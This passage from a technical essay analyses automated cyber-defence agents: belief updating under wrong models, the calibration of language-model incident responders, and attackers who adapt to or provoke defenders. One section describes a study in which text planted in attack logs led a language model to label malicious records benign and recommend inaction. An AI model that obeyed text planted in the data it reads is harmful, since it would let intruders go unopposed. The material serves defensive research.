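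Responses can also create blind spots, as the Swedish researchers found when their isolation command cut machines off from the monitoring servers. In Gao and colleagues' test network, one gateway routes the traffic, runs the Snort detector and applies the firewall rules. A block there can reduce the alerts without removing the intruder.

Suppose the defender blocks a connection and thinks there is a 20% chance that the intruder is still on the server. Its detector normally raises an alert in 60% of steps with an intruder present and in 10% without one. Five steps without an alert would then lower that estimate to 0.4%. But if the block has also silenced the detector, those steps contain no information and the chance is still 20%. A defender that doesn't know the detector is silenced would skip the two-minute check from the earlier example, which is worth making against a slow intruder at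 20% but not at 0.4%.

Hammar describes a similar error about the effect of a response. A defender blocks all incoming connections, and its model treats this as certain to end the intrusion. But the attacker has installed a backdoor that communicates through outgoing connections, so the intrusion continues. Hammar calls such a model misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters would make it match reality.

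### What a defender learns when every model is wrong

An obvious answer is to let the defender keep learning. Hammar's thesis develops a method for this, which also appeared in a journal as *Adaptive Security Response Strategies Through Conjectural Online Learning* (2025). The defender begins with a list of candidate models and a weight for each. At every step it does three things:

1. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the latest observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
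2. It draws one candidate at random, in proportion to the weights.
3. It plans a few steps ahead as if that candidate were true, and takes the first action of the plan.

The thesis proves that if the network's parameters stop changing, the weight ends up on the candidates with the smallest discrepancy

$$K(\bar\theta) = E\left[\ln \frac{P(o \mid \theta)}{P(o \mid \bar\theta)}\right]$$

where θ is the true model, θ̄ is a candidate and o is an observation. The discrepancy is zero if the candidate predicts observations as well as the truth does. When the truth is missing from the list, the defender settles on whichever candidate predicts the observations best.

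The model that predicts best may not lead to the best decision. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises false alarms on 3.3% of harmless events, but the candidate models use false alarm rates of 1% and 10%. On harmless events, the discrepancy is 0.017 for the 1% model and 0.033 for the 10% model, so the weight shifts to the 1% model. After 500 observations, the odds in its favour are typically about 3,000 to 1.

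| False alarm rate | Belief after two independent alerts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the better fit) | 91% | Power off |
| 3.3% (the truth) | 47% | Wait |
| 10% (the worse fit) | 9% | Wait |

Learning has made the defender almost certain of the model that leads to the wrong action. The discrepancy measures how well a model predicts everything the detector reports, most of which is routine, and doesn't include the costs of a shutdown. It is also averaged over the situations the defender's behaviour produces. A defender that always shuts the server down at the second alert learns little about what would happen if it waited.

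Another theorem shows that planning ahead never gives a higher expected cost than the defender's starting policy, but that cost is calculated using the defender's own model. In the backdoor example, the plan to block incoming connections looks excellent by that measure. Hammar also bounds how far the resulting policy can be from the best possible one, and the bound shrinks quickly as the defender looks further ahead. The bound applies only if the model correctly predicts what will happen over the steps the defender plans for, and a misspecified model may not.

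The proofs hold only if every observation is possible under at least one candidate. If an event is impossible under all of them, the updating rule divides by zero. Hammar also doesn't guarantee that the defender's behaviour will converge, and gives an example in which it may not.

In one simulation, the attacker's attempts always succeeded, but none of the candidate success rates was above 80%. The weights still concentrated on the best-fitting candidates, as the theorem predicts. A longer list of candidates leaves less room for this kind of error but takes more time. In the experiments, the weights took about 13 minutes of computing to converge with two candidates and 30 minutes with 192.

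Hammar also ran the method on an emulated network, using the changing alert mix described above. The method blocked about as little client traffic as a Snort configuration that reacted only to high-priority alerts, and about as much attacker traffic as one that reacted to medium-priority alerts. It also adapted when the mix changed. But the defender's list held only two candidates, the true mixes before and after the change. The test therefore shows that the method can switch to a correct model it already has, but not how it performs on a live network when no candidate is correct.

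Even when the right model is on the list, the defender takes time to switch to it. If the defender has watched ordinary clients for 50 steps before the change, plain Bayesian updating leaves odds of several billion to one favoring the old model. It would take about 39 further observations of the same clients to make the two models equally probable, and until then the defender would mostly plan with the wrong one.

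*Online Incident Response Planning under Model Misspecification through Bayesian Learning* (Hammar and Li, 2025) applies Bayesian learning to incident response when the agent's model of the network is wrong. It combines this with belief quantization, which replaces the continuous range of beliefs with a finite set that a planner can handle.

According to *Misspecified Bayesianism*, a working paper in economic theory, a person who applies Bayes' rule to a wrong model can arrive at essentially any belief, provided that the starting beliefs give every state some probability and the number of states is finite. An auditor who confirms that an intrusion responder updates its beliefs correctly therefore learns very little about whether those beliefs are true. The auditor also has to compare them with what investigations later find.

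### How well language models infer an attack from the logs

A defender driven by a language model usually has no explicit model of how alerts arise. It reads logs as text and generates a description of the network's state, so its errors have to be measured directly.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 68,000 examples of incidents and responses. At each step, the model proposes three actions, predicts how recovery would proceed after each, and chooses the one with the shortest predicted recovery. They compared it with three larger models, all since superseded, on logs from 25 recorded attacks and five false positives. On average, 8% to 12% of the actions were ineffective and 3% to 4.5% of the recoveries failed, with the small model having the lowest rate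 on both measures.

These rates don't measure disruption, because the test counts any action that contributes nothing to recovery as ineffective, whether it is a redundant log search or a needless shutdown. Five false positives are also too few to estimate how often such a model would take a healthy payroll server offline.

The researchers prove that their selection step avoids useless actions if at least one of the proposals is useful and

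$$\delta > 2\eta\,\lVert J\rVert\,\big(\lVert\tilde J\rVert + 1\big)$$

Here δ is the smallest amount by which a useful action shortens the recovery, and η is the total error in the model's predicted probabilities for the next state. ‖J‖ is the longest expected recovery time from any state, and ‖J̃‖ is the model's estimate of it. If a recovery takes six steps and each useful action saves one, η has to be below 1/84, so the predicted probabilities may differ from the true ones by only 1.2 percentage points in total. For a 13-step recovery, the limit is about 0.3 points. The selection step can still work when the error is larger, but the guarantee no longer applies.

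In practice, the chance of a useless action fell roughly in a straight line as the model proposed more candidates, while the theoretical bound fell exponentially. Hammar and colleagues conclude that the bound's conditions weren't fully met, and point to the small number of simulated recoveries behind each choice. Shared mistakes would have the same effect. The bound multiplies the chances that each proposal is useless, but if the model has misread the log, all three proposals may be useless for the same reason. Hammar and colleagues recommend that, in most cases, a person validate the actions before they are executed.

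#### Recognising the attacker's steps

A later model of the same size was much better at tracking a recovery than at identifying the attack. Gao and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of at least 0.95 for whether each stage of the response was complete. Its results for the attacker's tactics varied far more:

| Tactic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Execution (running malicious code) | 0.94 | 0.97 |
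| Lateral movement (spreading to other machines) | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Privilege escalation (gaining greater control of a machine) | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Discovery (exploring the network) | 0.33 | 0.77 |

When the model reported privilege escalation, the step that could give an intruder root access to the payroll server, it was right only 38% of the time, well short of 62.5%. It also missed 42% of the real cases. Because the test used recorded incidents, a wrong label often means the model misread a real attack rather than flagged an innocent administrator. Precision would probably be lower on a network where most alerts are harmless. The model did better on tactics that were common in its training data.

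The same system estimates which machines are compromised by generating several answers and counting how often each appears. In two attacks on a network of five servers, nine of the ten server states were "compromised". The model put the probability of compromise at 74% to 96% for those nine and 8% for the one clean server. All ten estimates lie on the correct side of 62.5%, but a single clean server is a weak test of whether the model wrongly flags clean servers.

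Counting repeated answers measures a model's consistency. Ten answers from one model reading one log aren't independent, so if the model misreads the log the same way every time, the count will indicate certainty in a wrong reading.

Gao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, show how far such frequencies can be from the truth. For each of three simulated attacks on a network of about 33 components, they generated 20 answers from the same evidence. Attack steps that had happened appeared in anywhere from 15% to 100% of the answers. On average, the model found half of the "novice" attacker's steps, three quarters of the "experienced" attacker's and all of the "expert" attacker's. In the novice attack, 22% of the steps it did name hadn't happened.

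The 15% figure is for a privilege escalation. If the agent used that frequency as its belief in a root attack, it would wait and, given the payroll server's costs, miss a saving of 60. The five-server system keeps only the tactics that appear in more than half of its answers. That rule would have discarded three of the five steps in the novice attack.

#### Replaying the inferred attack

Gao, Chen and Li also tested a remedy in which their system runs the inferred attack on a virtual copy of the network and compares the result with the real evidence, including the alerts, the affected machines and any signs of a backdoor. If the two differ, the model can revise its answer once. This raised the average share of steps found from 50% to 60% for the novice attacker and from 76% to 87% for the experienced one. The share of answers that included the privilege escalation rose from 15% to 65%.

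A replay can show that an inferred attack would not have produced the observed alerts. Ruling out an administrator's routine work as another explanation requires replaying that work too. The evaluation also covers only three attacks, however many answers the model generated for each. The system took between 80 and 107 minutes on average to plan a recovery, so it is better suited to repair after containment than to deciding whether to isolate a server now.

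#### Taking the belief away from the language model

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) proposes that a separate program estimate the state instead of the language model. The program updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the language model receives only the result. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that a language model can become certain of the wrong explanation after a single informative observation, and that it may choose differently when the same evidence arrives in another order or wording. The design improved rewards and calibration on a textbook problem about choosing between two doors and in a simulated network attack.

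The separate program removes errors of reasoning, but it relies on a model of the network, which can still be wrong. The program itself can also contain mistakes. An earlier version of the published algorithm omitted the step that accounts for changes in the true state between observations. With that version, a defender in the payroll example that started out certain the server was clean would stay certain however many alerts arrived, because the program would never allow for a later intrusion.

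Published evaluations provide little evidence about whether an agent's confidence as a defender is justified. *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), a post about the OpenSec test, points out that OpenAI assessed GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber capability only with offensive benchmarks. OpenSec measures an agent's actions, which don't always reveal its beliefs. For example, Promptfoo's summary of the test reports a containment rate of 100% for GPT-5.2, but an agent that always acts might have been 65% or 99% sure.

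### Recalibration and warnings of unfamiliar conditions

The simplest way to correct an agent's overconfidence is to compare its past reports with what investigators found. If only half of its 0.9 reports were correct, the defender can read 0.9 as 0.5 and wait, which avoids the average loss of 20. A site needs about 64 investigated cases in which the agent reported 0.9 to distinguish a true frequency of 0.5 from the threshold of 0.625 by two standard errors. It also has to investigate a sample of the alerts the agent ignored, or it will never discover underconfidence.

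Recalibration corrects an average, which may conceal two very different groups. Suppose that in half the cases where the agent reports a probability of 0.9, it has seen two independent alerts, and the true probability is 91%. In the other half, the two alerts have the same cause, and the true probability is 9%. The average true probability is 50%, as in the opening example.

| Policy for the 0.9 reports | Average saving per report, compared with waiting |
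|---|---|
| Trust the report and power off | −20 |
| Recalibrate to 0.5 and wait | 0 |
| Find out which alerts share a cause, and power off only for independent ones | 23 |

Recalibration prevents the needless shutdowns but also lets real intruders stay. Recording which rules respond to the same log entry would help more, although it takes more work. Any correction the agent has learned may be wrong once the network changes.

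The defender could also monitor its alerts for signs of a change. In Hammar's example, high-priority alerts from clients rise from 5% to 30% of observations. A monitor that gave a warning when at least four of the last 20 observations were high-priority would detect this shift 89% of the time, and would give a false warning in fewer than 2% of 20-observation samples while the rate was still 5%. But it couldn't distinguish the change from an attack, because clients now look exactly as the attacker used to. The number of addresses involved would be a better clue. If every client starts to resemble an attacker within the same minute, a change in the software or the detector is a more likely explanation than hundreds of simultaneous intrusions.

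A monitor that flags unfamiliar conditions would miss duplicate alerts, since each one looks ordinary, but a new attack technique might well trigger it. If the defender is instructed to do nothing in unfamiliar conditions, the intruder with the newest technique gets the most time. A warning is a reason to doubt the stated probability, but the defender still has to decide how to respond.

### Acting on a range of probabilities

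When the defender can't tell whether two alerts are independent, it can treat the probability as a range from 0.09 to 0.91. Comparing expected costs then doesn't identify a single best action, because waiting is better at one end of the range and powering off is better at the other.

One way to choose is to minimise the largest possible regret, measured here against the best action for the true probability. At 0.91, waiting costs 91 and powering off costs 45, so waiting has a regret of 46. At 0.09, powering off costs 95 and waiting costs 9, a regret of 86. The comparison comes out differently if a standby server can take over at once, so that a needless shutdown disrupts nobody and k is 0:

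| Disruption penalty (k) | Largest regret of waiting | Largest regret of powering off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46 | 86 | Wait |
| 0 | 51 | 31 | Power off |

The evidence is equally unreliable in both rows, so unreliability alone can't be a reason to wait. With two actions, the regret rule amounts to comparing the middle of the range, here 0.5, with the action threshold. The threshold is 0.40 when the penalty k is 0 and 0.625 when k is 60, and the choice switches when k is 20. An organisation that sets its software to hold back whenever the evidence is unreliable is in effect assuming a high penalty for needless shutdowns.

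When a detector fails completely, the defender has to rely on whatever else it knows. On an ordinary day, that might be a one-in-a-thousand chance of an intruder, and it should wait. But if investigators have just confirmed an intruder on the neighbouring server and put the chance of a spread at 50%, the defender with a standby server should switch the payroll server off.

One weakness of the regret rule is that it uses only the ends of the range, so a careless designer can change the decision by extending one end. Widening the range to 0.09 to 1, just to be safe, moves the midpoint to 0.545. With a penalty of 25, the threshold is 0.52, so that precaution alone changes the decision from "wait" to "power off". The range therefore needs evidence, just as a single probability does. In this example, the lower end comes from assuming that the two alerts are copies, and the upper end from assuming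 that they are independent. Replacing the range with the probability from the favoured explanation can also do harm, as Mohammadi Ruzbahani's test with distorted probabilities showed.

A milder response reduces the harm from a wrong estimate. Ending the suspicious session is close to the best action at both ends of the same range of probabilities. At the costs given in the earlier example, its largest regret over that range is 14, compared with 46 for waiting and 86 for powering off when k is 60.

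Against a slow intruder, the two-minute check was worth making at any probability between about 2% and 94%. That covers the whole range from 9% to 91%, so the defender can decide to check without knowing which probability is right. Against the fast intruder, the check was worth making only between 10% and 66%. If two independent alerts really do mean 91%, the expected harm from waiting two minutes outweighs the benefit of checking, and ending the session first is the safer choice.

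## Attackers who adapt to the defender's rule for acting

Attackers who learn which alerts lead to a response can change their behaviour, so the chance that an alert is real comes to depend on the defender's rule for responding. This happens even though the sensor makes the same mistakes whatever the defender does with its alerts.

Suppose a company has records of 130 alerts about remote commands on the payroll server. Intruders caused 20 of the 25 alerts at night but only 5 of the 105 during scheduled maintenance. An intruder does 100 units of damage at night and 60 during maintenance, when an administrator is around to notice. Powering the server off prevents all the damage but costs 40 units, plus another 60 if the alert was false. Powering off is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that an alert is real exceeds 0.625 at night or 0.83 during maintenance. The defender powers off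 at night, when 80% of alerts are real, and waits during maintenance, when about 5% are. Over the 130 alerts, the damage and the cost of powering off total 1,600 units.

If the intruders learn this rule, all 25 of them will attack during maintenance. The five remaining night alerts then come from administrators, so the 80% estimate is wrong and every night shutdown is a mistake. Only 20% of maintenance alerts are real, which is still too few to justify a shutdown, and the cost rises to 2,000. An agent retrained on the new records would stop responding at night, the intruders would go back to attacking at night, and the cost would reach 2,500.

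### Hiding from the defender and provoking it

*Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* distinguishes a "Stealth" adversary, who avoids detection until the damage is complete, from a "Nuisance" adversary, who keeps setting off alarms. The Nuisance adversary may want administrators to disable or ignore the alarms before a different attack.

A stealthy attacker tries to keep the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way below the threshold for acting. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) notes that attackers have adopted legitimate programs and cloud services for their intrusions, which makes the evidence look like ordinary work. A threshold that attackers know about can still help, because it restricts them to quieter methods that may be slower or do less harm.

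The idea of provoking alarms dates back to at least March 2001, when the FBI warned of Stick, an unreleased program that automated floods of false alerts. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) explains that such floods work because operators can take in only so many alerts. It proposes limiting the number of alerts while keeping those that fit a threatening sequence of attack steps. An automated responder can keep up with the flood, but an attacker could then use false alerts to make it shut down services.

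Provoking false responses may take the attacker very little effort. In the base-rate example, two independent alerts meant a 91% chance of an attack. Among 100 such pairs, powering off the payroll server saves 60 in each of the 91 real cases and loses 100 in each of the nine false ones, a net benefit of 4,560. If an attacker can provoke a convincing pair for two units of effort, provoking 46 pairs takes 92 units, and the defender loses 4,600 by responding, which cancels the benefit of the rule. The share of real attacks also falls to 62%, just below the threshold for acting, and if the defender therefore stops responding, the real intruders go unopposed.

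### Setting a threshold that the attacker knows

Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, calculated how a defender should set a detector if the attacker knows the setting. Their threshold η is the amount of abnormal behaviour that triggers an alarm. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay δ(η) before the detector notices an attack. If the attack starts in period τ, the defender's loss over T periods is

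$$\text{loss} = T\,C\,F(\eta) + \big[\,D(\tau) + D(\tau+1) + \dots + D(\tau+\delta(\eta))\,\big]$$

Here C is the cost of investigating a false alarm, F(η) is the false alarm rate, and D(t) is the damage an undetected attack does in period t. The attacker's best response is to start at the time that maximizes the sum in brackets. The defender works out that response for every threshold and chooses the threshold with the smallest total loss.

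Ghafouri and colleagues applied this to one day of a water network's operation, where an attack on the pressure sensors does more damage when demand is high. They also let the threshold change during the day, at a cost of 10 per change.

| False alarm cost | Threshold | Attack starts | Damage | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Fixed, 5-hour delay | Hour 10 | 91 | 171.30 |
| 8 | Fixed, 6-hour delay | Hour 9 | 99 | 181.86 |
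| 8 | Changes during the day | Hour 13 | 39 | 138.88 |

The changing threshold makes the detector very insensitive for the first 11 hours, then cuts the detection delay to between one and three hours. It reduces the loss by 24%, almost entirely by reducing damage, since false alarms add about 80 to the loss in both cases. This reduction may be overstated. By the paper's definition, an attack that began in the first hour would run undetected until hour 12. Judging by the damage figures for the fixed thresholds, it would do more than 39 units of harm by then.

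The first row implies a false alarm in nearly half of all hours. That might be tolerable if each alarm leads to an inspection, but not if it shuts off the water. Including the cost of disruption in C would raise the best threshold and give the attacker more time.

In this model, the attacker can choose when to strike but can't cause a false alarm, because the false alarm rate depends only on η. The penalty for false alarms is also independent of the attacker's actions in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026). If an attacker could provoke m alarms, the loss would rise by mC. The best threshold would then depend on how much raising it makes alarms harder to provoke, an effect neither model includes.

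### Choosing a response with the attacker's next move in mind

Game theory can also guide the choice of response. Zonouz (2011), in *Game-Theoretic Intrusion Response and Recovery*, describes the Response and Recovery Engine, which treats an incident as a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker replies. Experts draw a tree showing which combinations of events would make a system insecure and which responses would reverse them. The engine then looks for the response that leaves the attacker with the least harmful best reply. Leaving out the chance that a move fails, the value of a state s is

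$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a,s') + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\min_{a'}\big[\, r(s',a',s'') + \sqrt{\gamma}\,V(s'')\,\big] \Big\}$$

The response a leads to state s′, and the attacker's reply a′ leads to s″. The reward r is higher when a response makes the system much safer at low cost, and γ gives less weight to later moves. The engine takes the minimum over replies, which assumes the worst case, because the attacker's goals are unknown.

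In one example, an intruder has compromised a generator's controller and the operators' main console on a power network. Staff can deal with only one at a time. The engine switches to the spare console first, because the intruder could otherwise take over one more server and disable the whole control system. Any one of the network's three generators can supply its customers, so the controller can wait.

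Zonouz compared the engine with a fixed table of responses, starting from 64 different states, against an attacker who always made the most harmful move. When the two sides took turns, the engine's recovery cost was never higher than the table's. When the attacker made two moves for each response, the engine's recovery cost was higher in five of the 64 cases, because it still planned for only one move. The engine anticipates the attacker's next move against a machine, but it estimates the reliability of alerts from past checks, so an attacker who has learned to provoke alerts could still mislead it about the current state.

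In Hammar and Stadler's 2023 model, the attacker sees every alert and every earlier response, while the defender sees only the alerts. Each side learns by repeatedly training against the other's past strategies. They approach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Both strategies include some randomness. The attacker does best when the defender puts the probability of an intrusion at about 0.25, which leaves the defender unsure but not so suspicious that it uses up its responses before the attack. Two fixed defender rules, one based on Snort and one that acted on any alert, did worse as the attacker adapted.

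Booker and Musman object that equilibrium policies are conservative and don't necessarily exploit a weak opponent. Such policies may also cause more disruption. In the earlier port-scanning example, blocking a scanner was worthwhile only if more than 18% of scans led to a root attack. A defender that prepares for the worst assumes every scan will lead to one, so it blocks them all.

Booker and Musman instead suggest estimating the attacker's policy from data and planning against that, which also makes larger problems solvable. This works better against a careless attacker, but it relies on past behaviour, which was also the weakness of the rule for night alerts. Their planner can also be set to assume a worst-case attacker, so a designer could compare the two plans and see how much worse the more protective one performs on an ordinary day.

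### Attacks on learned defenders

A learned defender's performance can depend heavily on the attackers it trained against. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) tested one of the two best CAGE-2 entries, without retraining it, against slightly altered versions of the standard attackers. In the worst case, the entry's score fell by 1,982%.

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, trained attackers specifically to beat existing defenders. Against four defenders in CAGE-4, these attackers increased the points the defenders lost by between 138% and 930% compared with the standard attacker, with an average increase of 628%. In another simulator, CyberWheel, they removed more than 99% of the defender's reward. An attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning increased the CAGE-4 losses by only 36% on average, and it did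 worse than the standard attacker against one defender.

These percentages can be large partly because the original losses were small. Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each defender, and the defenders never adapted in return. An intruder on a real network would have far fewer chances to practise, unless they had a copy of the defending software. We can't tell from the totals whether the defenders failed by waiting too long or by disrupting too much.

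Designers can train the defender against stronger attackers, but they have to keep doing it. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) addresses the problem that nobody yet knows how attackers will use newly gained actions. Its method trains attackers with the new actions, then adapts the defender to those attackers.

Attackers can also tamper with the evidence, because they write part of what the logs contain. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted misleading text in records of attacks and gave the records to GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated language model. In the worst case, the model labelled 68% of the malicious records benign. It also wrongly recommended doing nothing in up to 39% of cases. Across all the tests, the manipulation succeeded 26.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.8%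 with the best ones.

Earlier results poorly predicted which manipulations would work. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from published findings, and it predicted that one type of manipulation would succeed 92% of the time. That type never worked on the real model when the model was classifying records. All their manipulations aimed to make the defender wait, so the results don't show how easily planted text could provoke a shutdown.

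### What the safeguards cost against a real attack

An organisation could limit its agent to three shutdowns a day. Suppose an attacker provokes ten pairs of alerts and then breaks into the payroll server. Without the limit, the defender loses 1,000 on needless shutdowns and 40 on the justified one, a total of 1,040. With the limit, it loses 300 on needless shutdowns and 100 because it can't stop the intruder, a total of 400. But if the intrusion would do 1,000 units of damage, the limit raises the total to 1,300. The limit also gives the attacker an easy way to stop the defender from responding, since provoking three shutdowns takes only six units of effort. Passing further cases to a person would reduce this danger if someone is on duty. A limit would also contain the harm from a faulty detection rule when there is no attacker.

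A defender can try reversible actions first. The agent in *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) can isolate a machine, reboot it, or make it record more detailed logs. More detailed logging doesn't disrupt users and gives the defender better evidence, but it doesn't stop an intruder. In the earlier example, ending a suspicious session on the payroll server cost 10, disrupted legitimate work worth another 10, and prevented 60% of the damage. A provoked alert would therefore cost the defender 20 instead of 100, but a real intrusion would cost 50 instead of 40. Ending the session is the better choice unless more than about 89% of the alerts are real. An attacker who knows the order of responses may try to do the most damage before the defender reaches the stronger one.

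Requiring a second alert before a shutdown may make the defender much harder to fool if that alert comes from a system the attacker can't write to. If this raises the attacker's cost of provoking a shutdown from 2 to 32, the defender loses about three units for each unit the attacker spends, instead of 50. Two programs that read the same manipulated log don't provide this protection. The requirement also stops the defender from acting on real attacks that only one source detects. If each source independently catches 80% of intrusions, only 64% trigger both alerts, so the defender gives up the saving of 60 in 16% of intrusions. Waiting for the second alert may also give the intruder more time.

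**Randomised thresholds.** The defender can make its response unpredictable, an option Ghafouri and colleagues left for future work. In the example that opened this section, suppose the defender powers off the server after just over 40% of night alerts, chosen at random. An intruder can then expect to do slightly less than 60 units of damage at night, so it would do better to attack during maintenance.

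| Rule for night alerts | Cost if intruders keep their old habits | Cost if intruders know the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Never power off | 2,300 | 2,500 |
| Always power off | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Power off just over 40% of the time | 2,020 | 1,700 |

The random response deters intruders who know the rule from attacking at night, with fewer needless shutdowns than always responding. Once those intruders stay away, every night alert is false, but the defender has to keep shutting the server down at night to deter them. An agent that learns only from those false alarms would stop, and the intruders could return. Against intruders who don't adapt, the random response costs 420 more than always responding because it lets most night attacks continue.
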